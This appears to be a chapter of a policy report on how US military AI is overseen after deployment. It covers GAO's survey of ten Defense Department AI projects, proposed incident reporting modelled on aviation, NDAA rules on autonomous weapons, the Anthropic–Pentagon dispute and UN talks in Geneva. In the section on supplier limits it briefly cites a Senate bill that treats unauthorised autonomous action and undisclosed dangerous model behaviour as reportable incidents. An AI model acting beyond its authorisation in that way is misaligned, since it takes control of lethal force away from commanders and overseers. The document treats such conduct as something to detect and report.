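A plan of this kind requires someone to monitor the system after deployment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Department of Defense carries out its policy on "Responsible AI", which is supposed to make its AI safe and trustworthy and so speed up adoption. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. One of them, traceability, calls for methods, data and documentation that people can audit. A memorandum of May 2021 added six tenets for putting the principles into practice:

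- governance, meaning bodies and procedures that oversee AI;
- warfighter trust, through training, testing and monitoring;
- attention to risk throughout a product's purchase and life;
- requirements that take account of responsible AI;
- cooperation with allies, universities and industry;
- a workforce that understands the subject.

A 2022 plan divided this work into 64 lines of effort. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the policy, while the services and agencies carry it out in their own projects. The tenets are weaker than Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said they came from a memo and "not a department instruction", according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by the Arizona station KJZZ. She added that the department had still signalled to its staff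 that they should follow the tenets.

GAO surveyed ten services and agencies about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. However, all ten had taken at least one step on governance, and nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance.

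In at least three of the ten responses, the respondent did not know about later monitoring of the project. This shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher, so the survey covered fewer than 3% of them. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects, and this sample was not random. GAO cautioned against applying the findings to the whole department.

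Someone may still monitor the system when a respondent answers "don't know". KJZZ reports that some projects were at an early stage, when a team may not yet have written its monitoring plan. The respondent may also have worked on one part of the project while a colleague planned the monitoring. But monitoring depends on logs, which engineers have to design into the system. A team that waits until fielding to plan its monitoring may find that its software never stored the inputs, or that the supplier owns the data. The survey ran from June to August 2025, with project details current to March 2026, so some teams may have decided how to monitor their systems since then.

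*Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned Bot Mutiny blog post summarising the GAO report, describes two problems that bear directly on whether anyone could investigate a fault. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics, and a Marine Corps respondent said that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. Each point comes from a single response, but if the Air Force complaint is typical, investigators could have a complete log of inputs and outputs and still be unable to rerun the model without the supplier's help.

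The central office that helps projects apply the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts by February 2026, and officials expected to fill few or none of the others during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that lets the services share their experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four services or agencies said collaboration could have eased problems they faced during that time.

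Each service is responsible for its own projects, so the department has more monitoring staff than these three people. The shortage matters more for problems that span services, such as when two programmes use the same flawed model without their teams knowing it. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter setting out its duties and meeting schedule, and that it address the office's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had carried out neither by 22 October.

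### Learning from incidents as aviation does

The House version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a central programme to report, track, analyse and fix "covered" AI incidents, according to the House Armed Services Committee's summary. It would amend the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. The programme would also deal with vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that may not have caused harm yet. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), calls it the first programme of its kind and notes that it includes protected disclosures, but finds other details vague.

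Military aviation has had to solve many of the same problems. The US services sort aviation mishaps into classes by injury and cost. The most serious, Class A, includes those that kill someone or destroy an aircraft. The services also record flying hours, so they can compare mishap rates as well as totals. After a serious mishap, safety investigators look for causes and ways to prevent another. They can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use those protected statements to punish anyone, so a pilot can admit a mistake without the admission being used against them. A separate legal investigation collects its own evidence, which can be used to discipline people, settle claims and inform the public.

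AI reporting needs both parts of that arrangement. An operator who approved 50 recommendations without checking them knows best why the checks failed, but is unlikely to come forward if the report goes straight to a prosecutor. Still, protecting the report should not prevent the investigation of an unlawful strike. The same protection should cover a supplier's engineers who report a fault against their employer's wishes, and the supplier should still have to correct the fault. Whether the House programme would do these things depends on the details that Wiley finds vague.

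Aviation's incident classes would not transfer as easily. A plane crash is obvious, but if a strike hits the wrong building and fighters happen to be inside, there is no accidental loss to classify. An AI programme would therefore have to grade incidents partly by the harm that the same fault could do elsewhere. It would also be impractical for people to write a report on every error. The surveillance software in the earlier example raised 999 false alarms among 100,000 vehicles, and a report on each would make the important reports hard to find. Software could count such routine errors automatically, while people would report strikes on unintended targets, near misses, faults that operators could not stop and any sudden change in a machine's behaviour.

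A fault in a model can also affect far more systems than a worn part on one type of aircraft, because the same model may run in drones, command posts and intelligence software across several services. A shared record of which systems use each version would show who else is exposed. The services would have to guard that record closely, since an enemy who learned that a certain paint pattern defeats a model could use it before engineers fixed the fault. The services could still immediately warn every unit that uses the model which conditions to avoid, and share the method of attack only with the people repairing it.

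## Checks by legislatures, auditors, companies and treaty bodies

Under the House's incident programme, the Department of Defense would still collect reports about its own systems. An outside body must be able to see the evidence and make officials respond before the system changes again. In the United States, Congress has the widest powers of this kind. It uses many of them through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending.

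### What Congress already learns

Congress has expanded its oversight of Directive 3000.09 in three successive defence acts, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The act for fiscal 2024 requires the defence department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver of the directive. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but can include a classified annex.

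NSPM-11 ordered the department to issue the update by early September. The public has not seen the text, but if the department issued it on time, the committees should have heard about it by early October under the briefing rule.

Congress receives notice of a waiver after it has been granted. If the deputy secretary grants one on 1 March, the notice can arrive on 31 March, by which time a unit may have been using the weapon for a month. The committees can then hold a hearing or restrict money in the next bill, but they cannot cancel the waiver themselves. They would receive no notice about a drone that a service had classed as semi-autonomous, because it never needed a waiver. Basumallik and colleagues also want Congress to require a new notice when a waiver outlasts its estimated duration. Without one, an exception for a single emergency could last for years.

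Section 1535 of the 2026 act also created a steering committee for advanced AI. The deputy secretary, who grants the waivers, co-chairs it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who helps approve autonomous weapons. Congress is therefore using the committee to make senior officials plan, without giving outsiders a say. By 31 January 2027 the committee must send Congress a report containing a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people can). The report must also forecast how the technology will develop, what adversaries may do with it, and how the department will ensure that people still make the appropriate decisions.

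The committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. The department had to set it up by 1 April 2026, but by the end of June no public information showed whether it had. Congress can check whether the report arrives on time, but it would struggle to call the contents inadequate because the act sets no standard for them.

Section 1533 comes closer to setting a deployment threshold. It requires a team of technology officials to produce a standard way of assessing the department's AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Congress left the team to set the pass marks. It also defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so the 2028 deadline might not cover a targeting program that only 300 officers use, even if the program influenced every strike in a campaign.

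When reports are late, Congress can withhold money. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a copy of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, includes a limit on the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. A letter from a single senator is much weaker. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on the steering committee within 60 days, but the department could ignore his letter without breaking any law.

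### The proposals for fiscal 2027

The House bill would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with the 90 days in NSPM-11. The new policy would need procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. An investigator could easily check this by looking for their names in the file.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version has many more requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write into law the directive's review process and its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would specify what weapons must be able to do. Some of these requirements would be much easier to verify than others.

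| Senate requirement | What an outsider with access could check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision, with a way to intervene or stop the system | Whether the controls exist and work | Whether the operator can use them in time |
| Adequate monitoring data for the people in control | What the console shows | How much is adequate |
| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | The record for a particular strike | Whether anyone can interpret the logic of a complex model |
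| Tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | Test plans and results | The highest acceptable failure rate |
| A store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Whether entries match the logs | Whether crews recognise and report faults |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Whether someone has written down which decisions people make | Whether those decisions are enough |

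The base-defence gun could satisfy the rule on stopping even though its operator needs 16 seconds and has only 10. The bill would improve supervision more if it required programmes to measure both times and record them in the approval file. A munition that searches for targets beyond radio contact raises a harder problem, because nobody can intervene once it loses its link. Negotiators would have to decide whether limits set before launch count as supervision. If those limits do not count, the rule would prohibit a class of weapon that the directive permits.

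The committee also included one absolute ban, on letting autonomous systems or AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The text does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate bill would forbid using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

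Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, contributed the idea of "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that his amendment would prevent the removal of people from the chain of decisions that leads to a strike, and so would effectively override the part of NSPM-11 that orders a new directive. A statute outranks a presidential memorandum, but the committee's text requires only that weapons *enable* commanders and operators to exercise this responsibility. Kelly's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), also sets requirements for human judgment without changing the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. An officer who is able to judge may still approve 50 targets in an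 hour, and the duty to keep records would do more to expose that officer than the phrase about responsibility.

Small differences in definitions could matter more than either phrase. Kelly's bill covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets without further human intervention. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, published on govinfo, covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Read literally, the word "or" would extend the bill to cover a missile that homes in on an aircraft a pilot has chosen, because the missile engages the target on its own. The bill might also cover targeting software, if lawyers accepted that the software was part of a weapon system.

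Section 917 of the Senate bill concerns a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association describes the command as mandatory, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that the committee wants to permit but not require it. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, says that the commander would be the main operational test authority for these systems and could buy limited test and prototype equipment, with no contract above $20 million.

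Combining these jobs could speed up learning, since the people who test a drone would hear quickly from those who fly it. It would also let an organisation that wants to field drones judge whether they are ready. The Senate bill would provide a second opinion by making the independent operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work as expected. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

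### Where the bill stands

By early December 2026, the defence act for fiscal 2027 had not become law. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. The Senate committee had approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9, and Kelly voted against it despite his amendment. On 14 July, a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes supporters needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

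Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that lawmakers were working on a negotiated version of the defence act in November. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected them to settle it at the same time as defence spending. Government funding expires after 11 December, and The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) describes talks on extending it for about three months. An extension that long would push the spending decision past early January, when this Congress ends and every unfinished bill lapses. Negotiators would then have to finish the defence act separately from spending or leave it to the next Congress.

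Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*, and will control the committees that can issue subpoenas. That may help them obtain documents about AI even if Congress drops the rules on autonomous weapons from this year's act. Congress's control over the new command already looks weaker. A headline in Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* describes support for the command in the act as "tenuous", and its planners believe the defense secretary can delegate enough authority for it to start without legislation.

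### Fixing human control in law

The strongest argument for a statute is that the department can rewrite its own directive, and may do so without telling the public. Britain's defence ministry can likewise rewrite its own rulebook on AI. Changing a statute takes another act of Congress, which anyone can read. A statute would also give auditors a firmer standard, because officials can dismiss a departmental memo as guidance more easily than they can a law. Senator Ruben Gallego complained in June that updating the directive would put more civilians at risk, and Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told reporters that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems", according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

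Supporters of leaving the matter to policy answer that Congress may set rules for weapons that engineers will have redesigned before the next vote. A required pause for human approval could also disable a ship's missile defences. In his January AI strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." If he is right, a law that causes a year of delay could do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. But that depends on how much delay a particular rule would cause, and keeping a target-selection record causes far less than a new round of live trials.

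A statute can also be too vague to control anything if it entrenches a phrase without defining it. Lushenko, who surveyed officers about AI, told the same reporters that both "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" are open to interpretation, partly because designers can argue that they have built the necessary checks into the weapon.

The two sides could agree on more than they do. Congress could require a named approver, a measured error rate for each important condition, a record of every use and prompt notice of exceptions. The department could set the acceptable error rates and revise them as technology changes. Basumallik and colleagues suggest keeping some power to waive a statutory rule but having that power expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to reconsider it. The Senate text does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether existing ones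 could continue.

### Auditors, inspectors general and secrecy

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to the records of the agencies it audits. If an agency refuses, GAO's head can make a formal request, wait 20 days, report the refusal, wait another 20 days and sue. The president can withhold some records, including those on foreign intelligence. GAO's staff can hold security clearances and examine classified test results, so the office can often see more than any journalist or campaigner.

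GAO cannot order the department to do anything, and it works slowly. It finished surveying the ten AI projects in August 2025 and published its findings in October 2026. If engineers update a system's software every month, it will go through about 14 versions in that time. GAO is therefore well placed to find out whether programmes keep records, monitor systems and follow up on faults, but not to decide whether a commander should suspend a system this week.

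The inspector general works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. The office can demand internal records and subpoena documents and witnesses from outside the government, including suppliers. When it finds an especially serious problem, it must tell the secretary at once, and the secretary must pass the report to Congress within seven days. The secretary can also stop an investigation that touches on sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other matters of national security, but Congress must be told within 30 days. An inquiry into targeting software during a war would touch on several of these subjects.

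Congress can require the department by law to follow auditors' recommendations. The Senate's 2027 bill would do this for GAO's recommendations on war games in the Indo-Pacific region and the inspector general's recommendations on the welfare of military working dogs. Congress could do the same for recommendations on monitoring AI and set a deadline for each office.

Secrecy affects some of these bodies more than others. Auditors may read a classified report and publish a shorter public version, but members of Congress who learn of a fault may be unable to describe it to outside engineers who could explain it. For the most secret programmes, the secretary can limit some information to the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees. The notice of a waiver is unclassified, but it helps the public only if someone publishes it.

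The department has good reason to hide some test results, since an enemy who reads that a drone fails in fog can use smoke against it. But it could usually publish how many waivers it granted, whether testers completed their plan, and whether anyone monitors the system, without revealing where the system fails. Auditors could confirm the results that stay secret. The public would have to rely on the auditors' judgment, but that is better than relying entirely on the people who bought the weapon.

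### Suppliers' limits on military use

A supplier may know things about its model that neither Congress nor the Pentagon knows. In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clashed with the Pentagon over how far that knowledge entitled it to restrict their use. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and it blacklisted the company when they could not agree. A US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by 1 October, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

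The government argues that elected leaders and the commanders who answer to them must decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president but have no control over a company's board. Commanders also need to know that software will keep working during an operation, and a company's veto could leave troops without it when they need it most. If each supplier imposed its own rules, one mission might depend on several incompatible contracts. NSPM-11 accordingly forbids companies to disable or materially change a system without the government's approval.

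Defenders of company limits reply that when Congress has not defined human control and the department can rewrite its own policy, permission for "any lawful use" leaves much of the decision to the department. They also argue that declining to sell a product for a particular purpose is different from switching it off during a battle. A company that agrees its limits before signing a contract has not vetoed any operation, and the government can look for another supplier.

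The ease of finding another supplier also makes company limits a poor safeguard. If one firm refuses to support a weapon and a competitor agrees, the weapon goes ahead, possibly with a worse model. Companies have commercial reasons to loosen their rules, and an owner can change them without consulting anyone outside the company. The public cannot confirm that a firm enforces its limits on a classified network, and sometimes the firm cannot confirm it either.

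After the strike on the school in Minab, people speculated that Claude had played a part. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Claude was in use on the first day of the campaign. But they also report that the technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed the Maven targeting system, the officials behind it and an outdated database much more than he blamed Claude. Anthropic could provide useful evidence in such a case only if it had the prompts, outputs and model version used that day, and those may belong to the government.

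Officials should distinguish a supplier's technical warnings from its moral objections. If a company says that it has never tested its model for choosing targets, or that the model fails too often, officials should treat this as evidence about the operating envelope and overrule it only for a reason backed by testing. If the company objects to autonomous weapons even when they are reliable, it can decline the work, but it has no special authority to decide for the country, as Congress does. The Senate committee's restrictions on lethal force and domestic monitoring overlap with much of Anthropic's two exclusions, so the principle that elected officials should decide supports a congressional vote on those restrictions at least as well as it supports leaving them to the Pentagon.

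Suppliers would be a more useful check if they had to report what they learned. One Senate bill, S. 4656, lists incidents that include unauthorised autonomous action and other dangerous model behaviour "not previously disclosed to the Department". A duty to report such incidents would let a supplier raise an alarm without giving it the power to shut the system off. But punishing a company for insisting on limits may make others slower to admit their models' weaknesses, so the duty would need to include protection for those who report.

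Congress may also find it harder to question suppliers directly. In November, President Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work and to cooperate with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. This may keep contractors from carelessly disclosing secrets, but it also gives the executive branch a chance to delay or shape the information Congress receives.

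### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, so the dispute is over whether to add specific prohibitions and restrictions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument before the November review conference, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

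The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Countries instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could still be a binding protocol. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

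About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Supporters could try to write a treaty in the General Assembly, which can act by majority, or among themselves, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Either route would avoid the veto in the Geneva talks, but the largest developers of autonomous weapons might never join the treaty. Staying in Geneva keeps those states in the negotiations but lets them weaken the text.

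The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people could be easier to verify than a general duty of human control, because inspectors might learn something from a weapon's sensors, target profiles and training. Verification would still be difficult, since two drones can look identical while only one has software that lets it find and attack targets on its own. The owner could also install that software after an inspection. No one could judge whether a weapon is unpredictable without a test, such as a maximum error rate in stated conditions.

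The convention has no inspectors to apply such a test. Procedural disagreements kept the November conference from reviewing how parties carry out the existing rules. A protocol would bind only the states that accepted it and would take effect six months after the twentieth acceptance. If the experts finish in late 2028 and 20 states take another year to accept the protocol, the rules would apply from about the middle of 2030. Countries that wanted faster results could agree to preserve targeting records and share specified parts after a disputed strike. Compliance with that agreement would be easier to verify than a commander's state of mind.

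States have agreed on non-binding declarations faster because these create no obligations. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI and autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. They commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, training against automation bias, testing for defined uses, auditable documentation, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. A summit in Seoul in 2024 produced a broader "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 countries supported. Such support can be fragile. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

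These texts describe sensible procedures that a ministry without its own could copy. But they set no maximum failure rate for weapons, and no foreign government can demand the test results or logs. A state could therefore endorse the texts in full and still field a poorly tested drone, and no one could prove a breach.

### Which body can answer which question

Officials can use the outside bodies for different tasks, but they cannot rely on treaty conferences to audit drones or on auditors to stop attacks.

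| Question | Body best placed to answer | Access | Power and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the law forbid a use altogether? | Congress, for US forces | Briefings, hearings and classified reports | Can legislate and withhold money, usually once a year |
| Did officials skip the senior review? | Congressional defence committees | Written notice of each waiver | Learn within 30 days; cannot cancel the waiver alone |
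| Did the system, and the team using it, pass realistic tests? | Operational test office, inside the department but outside the services | Test plans, data and trials | Approves test plans for major programmes and reports before full production |
| Does anyone monitor systems after fielding? | GAO | Most agency records, including classified ones | Recommends changes; often takes more than a year |
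| Did officials hide a fault or ignore the rules? | Defense Department inspector general | Internal records and subpoenas to suppliers | Can report serious problems within days; the secretary can block some inquiries |
| Has a model developed a new fault? | Supplier | The model itself, and logs if the contract allows | Can warn at once; needs approval to disable or materially change the system |
| Should a unit stop using a system today? | No outside body; the military commander | Live reports from operators | Can act immediately |
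| Which limits should apply to every country? | Parties to the weapons convention | What governments choose to disclose | Need consensus; the current mandate runs for two years |
| Does another country observe those limits? | No body at present | Public evidence and national intelligence | Nobody can compel inspection |
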